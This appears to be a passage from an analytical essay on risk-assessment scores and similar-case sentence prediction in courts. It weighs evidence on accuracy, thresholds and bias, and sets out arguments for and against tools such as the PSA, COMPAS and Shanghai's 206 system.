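The judge would see a 3 for missing court, a 4 for a new arrest, and a flag. Small changes in the facts can change these results. If Ellis had missed the hearing 23 months ago instead of 30, he would have a 4 for missing court and a 5 for a new arrest. If he had turned 23 the day before the robbery, his new-arrest score would be 3. Any tool that sorts people into bands has cutoffs like these, so a score can change on a person's birthday even though their risk presumably does not.

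### From points to a recommendation

The PSA's scores are ranks on a scale, not percentages, so a judge who sees a 4 needs to know how people with that score have done locally. A leaflet from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, posted by Fresno County, California, gives a success rate of 89% for people who score 1 for missing court and 85% for people who score 2 for new arrests. Counties can check such figures against their own records. The Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) compared scores with outcomes for people released there between 2016 and 2020. For new arrests, the failure rate rose by roughly the same amount with each step up the scale, with small departures in the middle.

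Before a jurisdiction starts using the PSA, it must write a "release conditions matrix", a local policy that turns scores into advice by matching them to conditions of release. In the Fresno leaflet's example, a person with scores of 1 and 2 is released on a promise to appear, while a person with scores of 5 and 6 is released with supervision and support from pretrial services. Another county could recommend cash bail for the second person. The PSA assigns points the same way everywhere, but recommendations vary, so Ellis might get different advice in another county.

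### COMPAS, LSI-R and machine learning

COMPAS, which the company Equivant (formerly Northpointe) sells for use in bail, sentencing and other decisions, is much harder to describe because the company publishes little about it. *Psychological AI* reports that it uses more than 130 variables and has been used on over a million defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct the formula found something close to a weighted sum, so the company may be keeping an ordinary formula secret. The secrecy was still the main grievance in the Loomis case, in which a Wisconsin defendant challenged his sentence.

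The LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised) dates from the 1990s and is among the most widely used tools in the world for sentencing and probation. It came out of a tradition in clinical psychology and criminology in which researchers use theory and earlier studies to decide which factors to include in the score and how to combine them, whereas a machine-learning system would learn this from the data.

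Courts rarely use machine learning for risk scoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one example, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. One reason is that machine learning may not help much. It does best with material such as text, images or sound, where the patterns are complicated, and a criminal record can be reduced to a few simple facts. Studies comparing machine learning with older methods have had mixed results.

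The other reason is that nobody in the courtroom can follow these models' calculations. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of the models, warns that their opacity could undermine transparency and impartiality, and recommends methods that show how much each variable contributed. With the PSA, a defence lawyer can work out each variable's contribution by hand.

### How accurate the scores are

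The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a tool when the outcome is rare. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) analysed about 90,000 Pennsylvania cases, in which about 3.8% of defendants missed court. A rule predicting that every defendant would appear would be right about 96% of the time but would identify none of those who missed court.

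Researchers therefore mostly report the AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a random person who reoffends above a random person who does not. Suppose two people, with scores of 5 and 2, have new arrests, and five people, with scores of 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, do not. Pairing each person in the first group with each person in the second makes ten pairs. The person with the 5 ranks above all five people in the second group, which counts as five. The person with the 2 ranks above one, ties with two and ranks below two. Each tie counts as half, so this adds two more. The AUC is 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

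Real tools have AUCs close to the one in that example. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues, in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 participants. When Dyevre and Shahvaroughi include smaller studies, the range widens to 0.42 to 0.82, where an AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing. An older review they cite, covering 68 studies in thirteen countries, found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general and 0.72 for violence.

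*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on arrests in Utah where judges decided without seeing the PSA. Among the people these judges released without cash bail, 9.8% of those for whom the tool would have recommended the same had a new arrest within two years, compared with 17.4% of those for whom it would have recommended stricter terms. The tool identified a group with nearly twice the risk, but more than four in five people in that group had no new arrest. The comparison may slightly understate how well the tool predicts risk, because the judges chose whom to release and may have picked the safer people among those with bad scores.

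The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a tool doubled everybody's percentage, its AUC would stay the same, but it would badly mislead a judge about the size of the risk. Calibration guards against this. If a tool is calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk should go on to do what it predicted. Calibration is not enough by itself either. If 20% of all defendants miss court, a tool that gives every defendant a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

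Judges who read a percentage rely more on calibration than on the AUC, but Fazel and colleagues found that most studies of sentencing tools reported neither calibration nor the rates of false positives and false negatives. Most of the studies also had a high risk of bias. The tools have some predictive power, but it is much less certain which is best or how well any of them would work in a new place.

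### Where to draw the line

A judge must either detain a defendant or release them, so there has to be a threshold at which the risk is high enough to justify detention. Statistics alone cannot determine that threshold. Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants: 600 with a 10% risk of a new arrest, 300 with a 25% risk and 100 with a 50% risk.

| Policy | People in jail | Of these, people who would have had no new arrest | New arrests among people released |
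|---|---|---|---|
| Detain only the 50% group | 100 | 50 | 135 |
| Detain the 25% and 50% groups | 400 | 275 | 60 |

The stricter policy avoids 75 arrests by jailing 225 more people who would have caused no trouble, or three for each arrest avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a needless detention is compared with a new offence. If one new offence is as bad as c needless detentions, detaining someone with risk p makes sense when p × c is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is greater than 1 / (1 + c). The threshold is a 50% risk if c is 1 and a 10% risk if c is 9, so two people can accept all the tool's risk estimates and still disagree about whom to detain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see much of the difference between lenient and severe judges as a preference for one type of error over the other.

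The choice is easy to miss once it is built into a category or a recommendation. Whoever decided that Ellis's 8 out of 10 in the invented tool should be labeled "high", or that a PSA score of 4 should lead to cash bail, had a value of c in mind or acted as if they did. Advocates can fairly reply that people can see and argue about the choice in a county's written matrix, whereas they can't see each judge's private threshold.

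The calculation also assumes that detention prevents the new offence. For cash bail that is often doubtful, since a person who pays is free to offend. Imai and colleagues think this is a basic flaw in risk scores, which estimate what would happen without intervention and leave out what the intervention would change. They divide defendants into four groups:

| Group | If released without cash bail | If the judge sets cash bail |
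|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

Bail helps only with the "preventable" group and harms the "backlash" group, which might include someone who loses a job while in jail and steals after getting out. A risk score cannot separate "preventable" people from "hopeless" ones, because both are arrested again if released. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would estimate the chance of belonging to each group and let a court give extra weight to the regret of having burdened someone who was safe all along. They have worked out how to evaluate decisions using these groups but have not built the score. Building it would be hard, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail. Their criticism of risk scores seems right,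 and it applies even to a perfectly accurate one. It is weaker where the choice is between release and secure detention, because a person in jail cannot easily miss court or rob a shop.

### The case for showing judges a score

Advocates point out that bail judges already have to predict a defendant's risk, and that without a score they rely on experience and a quick look at the file. The Arnold Foundation complained that low-risk people who could not afford bail sat in jail for long periods, while courts often released high-risk people. It blamed the habit of deciding mainly by the charge, and wanted judges to consider the person's risk instead.

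Good evidence shows that judges predict differently from one another. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They looked for short decision trees that would reproduce each magistrate's rulings through a chain of yes-or-no questions about things like age and earlier warrants. Some cases fitted none of the good trees. The team checked a sample of these by hand and traced every case in the sample to errors in the records, charges in other counties, or details missing from the data. Excluding such cases, a short tree could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates.

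So these magistrates were already applying something like a formula, but each had a different one. When the team matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger, which would matter to Ellis. The choice of magistrate seems to matter a great deal in contested cases, but the sample probably overstates the problem for bail as a whole, because the team left out the easier cases in which magistrates agreed to release without a hearing.

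If most judges follow a few rules rather than weighing the whole person, a published formula has the advantage that people can inspect it. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to report the three scores separately, calculate them by computer, and print the person's result on each of the nine factors. If a clerk has put Ellis's missed hearing in the wrong year, his lawyer can find the mistake and recalculate the score. If a factor turns out to predict nothing, the formula's makers can drop it for everyone at once. By contrast, a research team needed thousands of decisions to reconstruct the Harris County magistrates' rules, and the magistrates themselves may not know them.

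The argument is persuasive for the PSA but doesn't apply to every tool. Outsiders can't check COMPAS in the same way because Equivant keeps its formula secret. Manchanda and colleagues favour simple, open formulas over secret ones, but they also insist on keeping a human decision-maker, partly because errors in criminal records are common. Central correction also has a drawback, since a mistake in the formula affects every defendant until somebody fixes it.

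Advocates also argue that formulas predict reoffending better than people do. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid cast doubt on this when they found that laypeople recruited online could do so about as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, if they get any, so the version without it is closer to a courtroom. However, the participants were not judges, and they saw only a list of relevant facts, whereas real case files also contain much irrelevant information. Researchers had to use court records to test whether a formula could predict better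 than real judges.

### The New York bail study

In the best-known attempt, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They chose bail because the decision depends heavily on a prediction. The law limited judges to considering risk, so a judge who seemed to predict badly was less likely to be pursuing some other aim. The team trained a machine-learning model on what released defendants did. The model builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

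Risk-scoring models are hard to test because nobody learns whether a jailed person would have come to court. Judges see things that the data leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, so the people they jailed may have been more dangerous than released people with the same age and record. Assuming that the two groups would have behaved alike could therefore make a model seem right to release people whom the judge had good reason to hold.

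Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided having to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They used the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge with the same mix of cases releases 80, and 15 of them miss court. The model then chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because all 90 were released, the researchers know how each of them behaved. If six of the model's ten missed court, the remaining 80 include only 12 who did. The model has matched the stricter judge's release rate with 12 failures instead of 15.

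That method works only for jailing additional people. Estimating the full gains also required simulating the release of people whom judges had jailed, so the team estimated how they would have behaved and tried a range of assumptions for those whom even the most lenient judges held. Following the model could have cut failures, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures. In the simulation, these gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

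The study also found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, including people with very little, rather than just the next riskiest. A model trained only to imitate judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their general approach without the lapses from case to case.

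Advocates sometimes apply these results too broadly. R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* cites the 24.7% figure, along with an 11.1% fall in rearrests, as what experts predict from "an objective assessment". But the figure comes from a machine-learned model that the researchers allowed to make every decision. Courts mostly use tools like the PSA, which scores nine factors with whole-number points, and judges are free to ignore them.

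Later work suggests that missing outcomes are a bigger problem for anyone building such a tool than they had seemed. In their Pennsylvania data, Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of handling people who had stayed in jail. One kept the recorded outcome, which is nearly always that the person appeared, since guards brought them. Another assumed that all of them would have failed to appear, and a third left them out. The other two reweighted the released cases to resemble the whole group, or borrowed outcomes from the most similar released people. The choice among these methods changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model did. To see why it can matter so much, suppose a court releases 70 of 100 people and 14 of them miss court. If all 100 had been released, the failure rate could have been anywhere from 14% to 44%, depending on how many of the other 30 would have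 missed court.

Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions in a 2024 paper. He estimated that at least 20% of judges there make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise his analysis as showing a clear improvement when an algorithm takes over only the decisions where judges make such mistakes. Having it take over all decisions may or may not be an improvement, depending on how one weighs jail against misconduct. This claim is narrower than the original one and probably safer. Their review also covers a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which found that some judges did better than the algorithm they were overriding. These judges seemed to make good use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances.

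The least favourable result comes from a field trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, which randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used the random assignment to calculate limits on how well the PSA would have done alone, since it decided no cases alone in the trial. It would have done worse than the judge, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who would have had no new arrest if released without it.

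This does not directly contradict the New York study. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their model with judges at the same release rate, so they were testing which could better identify risky defendants. The Dane County team tested a recommendation that combines the PSA's ranking with the county's own matrix, which tended to be harsher than the judge. With the same scores, a more lenient matrix would have produced fewer needless bail orders but more releases that ended in a new arrest. The trial is therefore strong evidence against automatically following that county's recommendations, but weaker evidence about how well nine factors can rank defendants by risk.

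## Turning similar cases into a predicted sentence

The two screens in Ellis's case look very different, but the software behind them is closely related. A short calculation turns a list of similar cases into a single number, and nearly the same calculation produces a risk score. Case lists and risk scores are therefore two ends of a range, and several of the tools that courts use fall in between.

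### From a list to a number

A retrieval system already holds what it needs to predict a sentence, because every case it finds has a similarity score and an outcome. The nearest-neighbour method takes the k most similar cases and averages their sentences, usually giving closer cases more weight:

predicted sentence = Σ wᵢ × yᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is the sentence in the i-th case, wᵢ is that case's weight, and the sums run over the k cases. The result is a predicted sentence, meaning a single sentence or narrow range that software computes from past sentences and offers for the present case.

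Suppose a search returns five cases with sentences of 24, 30, 36, 36 and 60 months. If the cases are weighted equally, the predicted sentence is their mean, 37.2 months. The median is 36. If the designers adjust the similarity measure slightly and a 120-month case replaces the 60-month one, the mean rises to 49.2 months. If a 36-month case replaces it instead, the mean falls to 32.4. The median stays at 36 throughout, so it is more stable, but it doesn't reflect the length of the longest sentence.

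Weighting by similarity often changes the prediction only slightly, and the choice of which five cases to include matters much more. If the 60-month case has a similarity of 0.9, the two 36-month cases 0.8, the 30-month case 0.7 and the 24-month case 0.6, the weighted prediction is 38.7 months, a month and a half above the plain average.

Averaging also discards the reasons for each sentence, so a judge cannot discount an unusual case. The five sentences on Ellis's screen average 54 months, but the average falls to 46.5 months without the sentence for the robber who kept the clerk in a back room.

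Some systems list similar cases without predicting a sentence. *From Docket Minutes to Case Trajectories* (2026) describes a dashboard for criminal court records that compares cases by their vectors and shows the nearest ones in a panel beside the case. The records include bond amounts, so averaging the bonds in that panel would turn the list into a bail recommendation. JSIN, which gives averages and medians but no cases, is closer to predicting a sentence.

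### A risk score also summarizes similar people

Ellis's risk score came with a note that 55% of past defendants with the same score were arrested again within two years. That figure is also an average, which the formula gives if each past defendant's sentence is replaced with a 1 for a new arrest or a 0 for none. The "neighbours" are everyone with the same score, weighted equally. If 200 people had Ellis's score and 110 of them were arrested again, the average is 110 / 200, or 0.55.

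The points therefore serve as a rough measure of similarity, since people can reach the same total for different reasons, just as they can reach the same offence level in JSIN. A predicted sentence depends on what happened to other people, so the objection sometimes made to risk scores, that they judge a person by what others did, could be raised against it too.

The tools still differ in what their data record and in whether the judge sees cases with reasons or only a number. Vincent Chiao, a legal philosopher whose 2018 article *Predicting Proportionality* defends sentence prediction, calls his proposal "predicting judicial opinion, not criminal behavior". A system trained on past sentences can at best predict what other judges would do, whereas people can check a risk score against events outside the courtroom.

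| Past data | Judge sees cases with reasons | Judge sees only a number |
|---|---|---|
| What judges decided | Ellis's list of five robberies | JSIN's median; a predicted sentence |
| What defendants did later | Histories of similar people after their release | The PSA; COMPAS |

The lower left combination is possible, but the usual risk scores do not work that way. A tool's form also does not show what data it uses. Government Technology's *Criminal justice algorithm predicts risk of biased sentencing* describes a model that looks like a risk score but uses about 57,000 federal sentences from 2016 and 2017 to estimate the risk that a judge will impose an especially long sentence.

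### How well software predicts sentences

Software predicts the charge far better than the sentence. *Case Retrieval for Legal Judgment Prediction in Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dou, 2023) describes a Chinese system that finds the most similar past cases, averages their vectors, and feeds the average into a neural network along with the facts of the new case. It gives the user a prediction but doesn't list the similar cases. On the smaller of two test sets, the system predicted the right charge 89% of the time but the right band of prison term, out of 11, only 38% of the time. An older model that retrieved no cases predicted the right band 41% of the time, so the similar cases do not seem to have helped much with predicting the prison term, which is the part a sentencing judge needs.

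Predicting a sentence from similar cases is difficult partly because past judgments do not always state the local rules behind them. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man in Hunan province who cheated a buyer out of 50,000 yuan. Under Chinese law, fraud carries a sentence of up to three years if the amount is "large" and three to ten years if it is "huge". Hunan's sentencing guidelines count 50,000 yuan as huge. The man had confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness, and the court sentenced him to three years. An earlier system that relied mainly on statutes and past cases missed the local threshold and suggested one to two years.

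Chen and colleagues trained a language model to search for information it lacked in statutes, law books, 200 local guidelines and more than 10 million criminal judgments. It got the Hunan case right. It chose the correct band out of ten in 46% of cases on one test set and 44% on another. A much older method that mostly counts words scored 42% on the first set and 33% on the second.

These percentages make the predictions look worse than they are, because some of the bands are only three months wide and a near miss counts as wrong. The model was also small, and the team expects larger models to do better. However, the test sets left out people with several charges and cases with life or death sentences, so they were probably easier than a real docket. If two judges would give the same defendant different sentences, no model can match both by predicting from the facts. Perfect accuracy is therefore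 possible only in a court without sentencing disparity, where judges would have much less need for the tool.

### Shanghai's "206" system

The best-known working system of this kind is Shanghai's "206", which offers both similar cases and predicted sentences. Xinhua's *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019) dates its launch to July 2017 and says it had helped with over 31,000 criminal cases by April 2019. At that time officials instead emphasised its use in checking a case's chain of evidence for logical flaws.

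In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin describe similar-case recommendation as the system's core. A prosecutor enters the details of a case, and the system finds similar ones and recommends an outcome based on patterns in past verdicts. It uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. It can also suggest whether to detain the suspect. American courts would use separate tools for these decisions, and some of the facts the system uses also go into risk scores.

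Prosecutors also use the predictions in plea talks. Under China's plea leniency procedure, which Wu and Lin say covers 87% of criminal cases, an accused person who admits guilt can receive a lighter sentence. A prosecutor may show the accused a prediction of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. The prediction can therefore shape the outcome before a judge has considered the case, and defence lawyers cannot check it because they have no access to the system.

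Using data from Shanghai's procuratorate, Wu and Lin found that cases handled with the system took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with its support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. They regard these as real improvements. But nobody assigned cases to the system at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and their summary gives neither the number of cases nor the method of comparison.

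Suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complicated ones, whether or not prosecutors used the system. If 86% of the AI-supported cases and 52% of the other cases were simple, judges would accept 75.8% of recommendations in the first group and 65.6% in the second. Wu and Lin report these same rates, so their result could occur even if the system had no effect. Simple cases also finish sooner, so the difference in case mix could explain some or all of the time saved.

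Even if the system raised the acceptance rate, the sentences may not have become fairer. The 206 system assists both judges and prosecutors, so the two may agree more often because they have seen the same number. Wu and Lin worry that prosecutors struggle to move away from the first figure on the screen. Their journal article, *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), also identifies problems with how people use the system and with the accuracy of its output. The time saving is the more plausible of the two benefits, since searching by hand is slow, but its size is uncertain.

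### The tool in Sabah and Sarawak

Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, have a tool that comes closer to giving judges a single number. According to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020), their courts began using it in February 2020 in drug possession and rape cases to make sentences more equal. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice what Malaysia can teach us* (2025) gives two names for it, the Artificial Intelligence Sentencing System and the Artificial Intelligence in Court System. *Sabah court passed four sentences with AI assistance* reports that the tool originally drew on the courts' own case records from 2014 to 2019.

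Malaysia extended the approach to courts on the peninsula in 2021. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice sentencing tools and regulations* (2026) lists what a judge or magistrate enters: the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, plus the quantity of drugs in a drug case. The system then recommends a sentencing range based on comparable past cases. Apart from the drug quantity, these inputs look a lot like those of a risk score, but the output is a sentence. Marital status and nationality have very little to do with how serious a crime was, and using them to find "comparable" cases assumes that they should affect the sentence.

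Courts in peninsular Malaysia also get recommendations based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak. That could make sentences more uniform across the country, but only by treating two states' practice as the standard. BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) reports that Kuala Lumpur's courts used the tool for 20 types of crime, and that the Bar Council complained that it was given no guidelines and no chance to gather lawyers' views.

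The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes three reported cases. In 2020 a magistrate in Sabah sentenced a man for possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The tool suggested ten months and the magistrate gave twelve, to deter others, but the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. In 2021 a Kuala Lumpur magistrate imposed a fine of 1,800 ringgit for an assault after the tool had proposed 800 to 1,000. In the third case, from 2025, a man with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine received the ten months that the tool recommended and lost his appeal. The tool recommended the same sentence for 0.01 grams as for 0.07 grams. There may be a good reason for this in the two men's records, but we can't tell from the recommendations alone.

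### Chiao's argument and the main reply

Chiao wants a tool much like these. A court would build a dataset of past sentences, and a judge would enter the relevant facts of a new case. The software would then predict what judges in that jurisdiction would regard as a proportionate sentence, meaning one that fits the seriousness of the crime. The prediction would be advisory. Judges would still give reasons and would set the prediction aside in highly unusual cases. Each new sentence would go into the dataset. Chiao expects the tool to make sentences for similar crimes cluster more tightly around their average.

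Chiao's proposal also doesn't require anyone to write down what makes a sentence proportionate. Mirko Bagaric and Gabrielle Wolf would program the aggravating and mitigating factors into the software, with a fixed weight for each. Chiao objects that this treats a sentence as a sum, when the same fact may count differently in different cases. Being the victim's brother might make a theft worse in one family and more forgivable in another. Prediction from past cases can pick up such patterns without a theory behind them, and judges can use it even if they disagree about what punishment is for.

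The main reply is that past sentences may be wrong. In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, Ryberg (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that the tool would make judges' sentences more similar, but asks why that would be better. The usual answer is that unequal sentences are disproportionate, but many philosophers who base punishment on desert think that courts already punish far too harshly. Andreas von Hirsch, one of the most influential, held that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes.

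Suppose three judges would give 24, 36 and 48 months for the same robbery, and the deserved sentence is 24. With the tool, they give 33, 36 and 39. The average is still 36 months, and three defendants, one before each judge, still serve a total of 36 months more than they deserve. The defendant before the harshest judge serves nine months less than before, but the one who would have received the deserved sentence now serves nine months too many.

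Chiao's supporters could say that an extra month is worse for someone who is already serving far too long, so spreading the excess evenly does some good. Ryberg says that nobody has worked out such a view, though it does not seem unreasonable. They could also say that equal treatment has value in itself. Ryberg answers that nobody knows how to weigh equality against getting the level of punishment right. That is a serious problem when a tool changes the level as well as the spread, but less so for Chiao's proposal as he describes it, because if the average sentence stays the same, there is nothing to weigh equality against. Real tools may change the level, though, since JSIN's default average leaves out probation and the Malaysian tool applies two states' sentences to the rest of the country.

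Thomsen (2020) similarly argues in *Iudicium ex Machinae* that software can learn to predict rain from records of when it rained, but that there is no comparable record of just sentences. He proposes that programmers write a theory of just punishment directly into the software, which brings back the disagreements Chiao hoped to avoid. Ryberg doubts that a dataset of ideal sentences would work in practice, because judges would have to decide a great many cases afresh and no legal system would accept a tool that recommended sentences far below those its legislature had chosen.

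Chiao has since argued that software should be compared with today's judges, not with an ideal. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that calling a change an improvement requires some idea of the goal. Reducing disparity is a reasonable aim on its own, and Ryberg does not show otherwise. But a court that adopts a predicted sentence to reduce disparity also adopts the severity of its past sentences, and it needs a separate reason to think that severity was about right.

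## The case for keeping both designs out of the judge's decision

Ryberg mainly doubts whether Chiao's tool would produce the right sentences. Other critics think judges should not have such aids at all. They have mostly attacked risk scores, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to similar-case retrieval.

### Judging people by what others did

Many critics believe that courts should judge people for what they did, not for what others of the same age or income went on to do. The law professor Sonja Starr built a well-known legal argument on this premise in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014). At the time, courts in at least 20 American states were using risk scores in some sentencing. Many of the scores counted gender, age, marital status, education or employment as well as the criminal record, so two people with the same crime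 and the same record could get different sentences because one was poor or male.

Starr considers this almost certainly unconstitutional. In cases about gender and about poor defendants, she writes, the Supreme Court has refused to accept unequal treatment based on group averages, even accurate ones, because "individuals are entitled to be treated as individuals". Defenders answer that a score only gives the judge information. Starr replies that a state would have no reason to put unemployment in the formula unless it wanted unemployed people to serve longer on average. She also thinks it matters little that the judge weighs other factors. If a man gets ten years and an otherwise identical woman would get seven, the crime accounts for seven of his years, but his gender alone accounts for the other three. Not all courts share her view, and Indiana's Supreme Court endorsed risk scores in sentencing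 in 2010.

Her objection is narrower than the premise, because she favours using data in sentencing and opposes only demographic, social and family traits. Ellis's invented score is a clear example of what she opposes, since it counts his lack of a job. The PSA is a marginal example because, apart from age, it counts only the charge and the record. Her objection also applies to retrieval that matches cases on such traits, as Malaysia's tool does with marital status and Shanghai's does with employment history. It applies much less when the tool matches on the knife, the injury and the plea.

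Bail law expects judges to treat an old missed hearing as a sign that a defendant may miss another. That inference rests only on evidence of how other people behaved, so a broader objection that ruled out criminal records for this reason would also forbid judges to draw it themselves.

### Judges generalize too

The best reply to Starr is that judges without a score also predict who will reoffend, and probably use age, gender and poverty to do so without anyone seeing it. In Harris County, for example, magistrates' bail decisions mostly followed a few simple rules about things like age. Without a score, Ellis's judge may therefore apply a private rule about 22-year-olds to him.

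Starr concedes that judges may now give some of these traits more weight than a formula would, and that a score that leaves out race might lead judges to rely on race less. But she argues that a state is not legally entitled to write discrimination into policy just because hidden discrimination is hard to eliminate. She also doubts that a score merely replaces the judge's own forecast. She suspects that it makes judges care more about risk, and so less about what the defendant deserves.

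To test this, she asked 83 criminal law students to sentence two men for stealing $100,000 worth of jewelry. Robert, a married executive, had stolen from his own company's stores over a long period and replaced the jewels with fakes. William, an unemployed 21-year-old high school dropout, saw an open display case and grabbed what he could. Robert's crime looks worse, but William looks more likely to reoffend. All the students read these facts, and about half also saw a risk score that rated Robert "low risk" and William "moderate-to-high risk".

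| Students | Longer sentence for Robert | Same sentence | Longer sentence for William |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the scores (43) | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| With the scores (40) | 8 | 9 | 23 |

The scores lengthened William's sentence relative to Robert's by about 20 months, against an average sentence of five years. William's rose and Robert's fell by similar amounts. Since both groups had the same facts, the scores seem to have changed how much the students cared about risk.

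Starr calls the result tentative, because law students reading four paragraphs are not judges with a real defendant in front of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on decisions in real courts, so the effect on judges is probably smaller. The shift was also not clearly a mistake, since the law requires judges to consider public safety and the students without scores may have neglected it. Still, the experiment weakens the reply that judges generalize even without a score, because giving them one may lead them to generalize more.

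### The look of science

Critics also complain that a tool makes an unfair practice look scientific. In 2018, 119 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, signed the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' statement on bail, *Pretrial Risk Assessments*. They wanted courts to end money bail and release most accused people without risk scores, which they said lent the system "a misleading and undeserved imprimatur of impartiality".

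The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group, had encouraged courts to adopt pretrial risk assessment tools, but it reversed its position in February 2020. "We were wrong," it wrote in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*. The group had always opposed using scores to decide who stays in jail, and now it also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews and electronic monitoring. Its main reason was racial inequality in the data behind the scores. It had also noticed that some places using the tools released many more people while many others did not, and it credited the successes to officials' commitment to jailing fewer people.

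A second paper, the Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), says that the tools "add a veneer of scientific objectivity" to weak guesses. Its best examples are misleading labels. Bail law is aimed at people who flee, but the tools predict any missed hearing, including one missed for lack of bus fare. Only about 3% of people released on felony charges miss court and are still missing a year later. The PSA's violence flag, which Ellis would get, is also misleading, because more than nine in ten people with that flag are not arrested for a violent offence while awaiting trial. A judge who sees the word "violence" beside Ellis's name could easily assume that most of them are.

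Better labels would fix much of this. The signers of the 2018 statement themselves ask that any tool still in use report the chance of success, and "more than 90% had no violent arrest" would probably alarm a judge less than a flag. Judges' unaided forecasts also carry authority they may not deserve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges can be swayed by a defendant's manner or their own tiredness.

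Other organisations kept supporting the tools. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA, 2020) recommended them in the same month that the Institute reversed its position, while also calling for an end to money bail. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018) replied to the civil-rights groups that it shared several of their goals but still thought the tools valuable. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, a later defence, argues that scientific evidence for the critics' fears "is lacking". The Institute's experience is also inconclusive, because a place that adopted a tool and saw no fall in its jail population might have had as many people in jail, or more, without it.

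This complaint applies less to retrieval, because a list of five judgments looks less scientific than a score. A predicted sentence is more open to it, because it can make a court's past severity look like a measurement of what a crime deserves.

### Who makes the policy choices

The signers of the 2018 statement call the decision about how much risk justifies jail "fundamentally political" and object that a label like "high risk" hides that decision. According to the Pretrial Justice Institute, the researchers who build a tool sometimes set the cutoffs for these labels, and sometimes a local committee negotiates them, perhaps considering how full the jail is. In California, 18 counties used a tool from Virginia and 17 used one from Ohio, while others used COMPAS, the PSA or a tool of their own. Two similar people a few miles apart could therefore get different ratings. Retrieval involves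 comparable choices that few defendants will ever hear of, such as which features count as similar and whether an average includes probation.

The usual reply is that people can at least argue about a published formula. Pennsylvania tested this when its Sentencing Commission spent years developing a risk tool for sentencing. Pruss (2023) reports in *Ghosting the Machine* that the Commission received more than 100 public statements between 2017 and 2019, nearly all hostile. In response, the Commission stopped showing judges the score and switched from predicting rearrest to predicting reconviction. It also dropped a scale for violent crime after outside reviewers found too many false positives.

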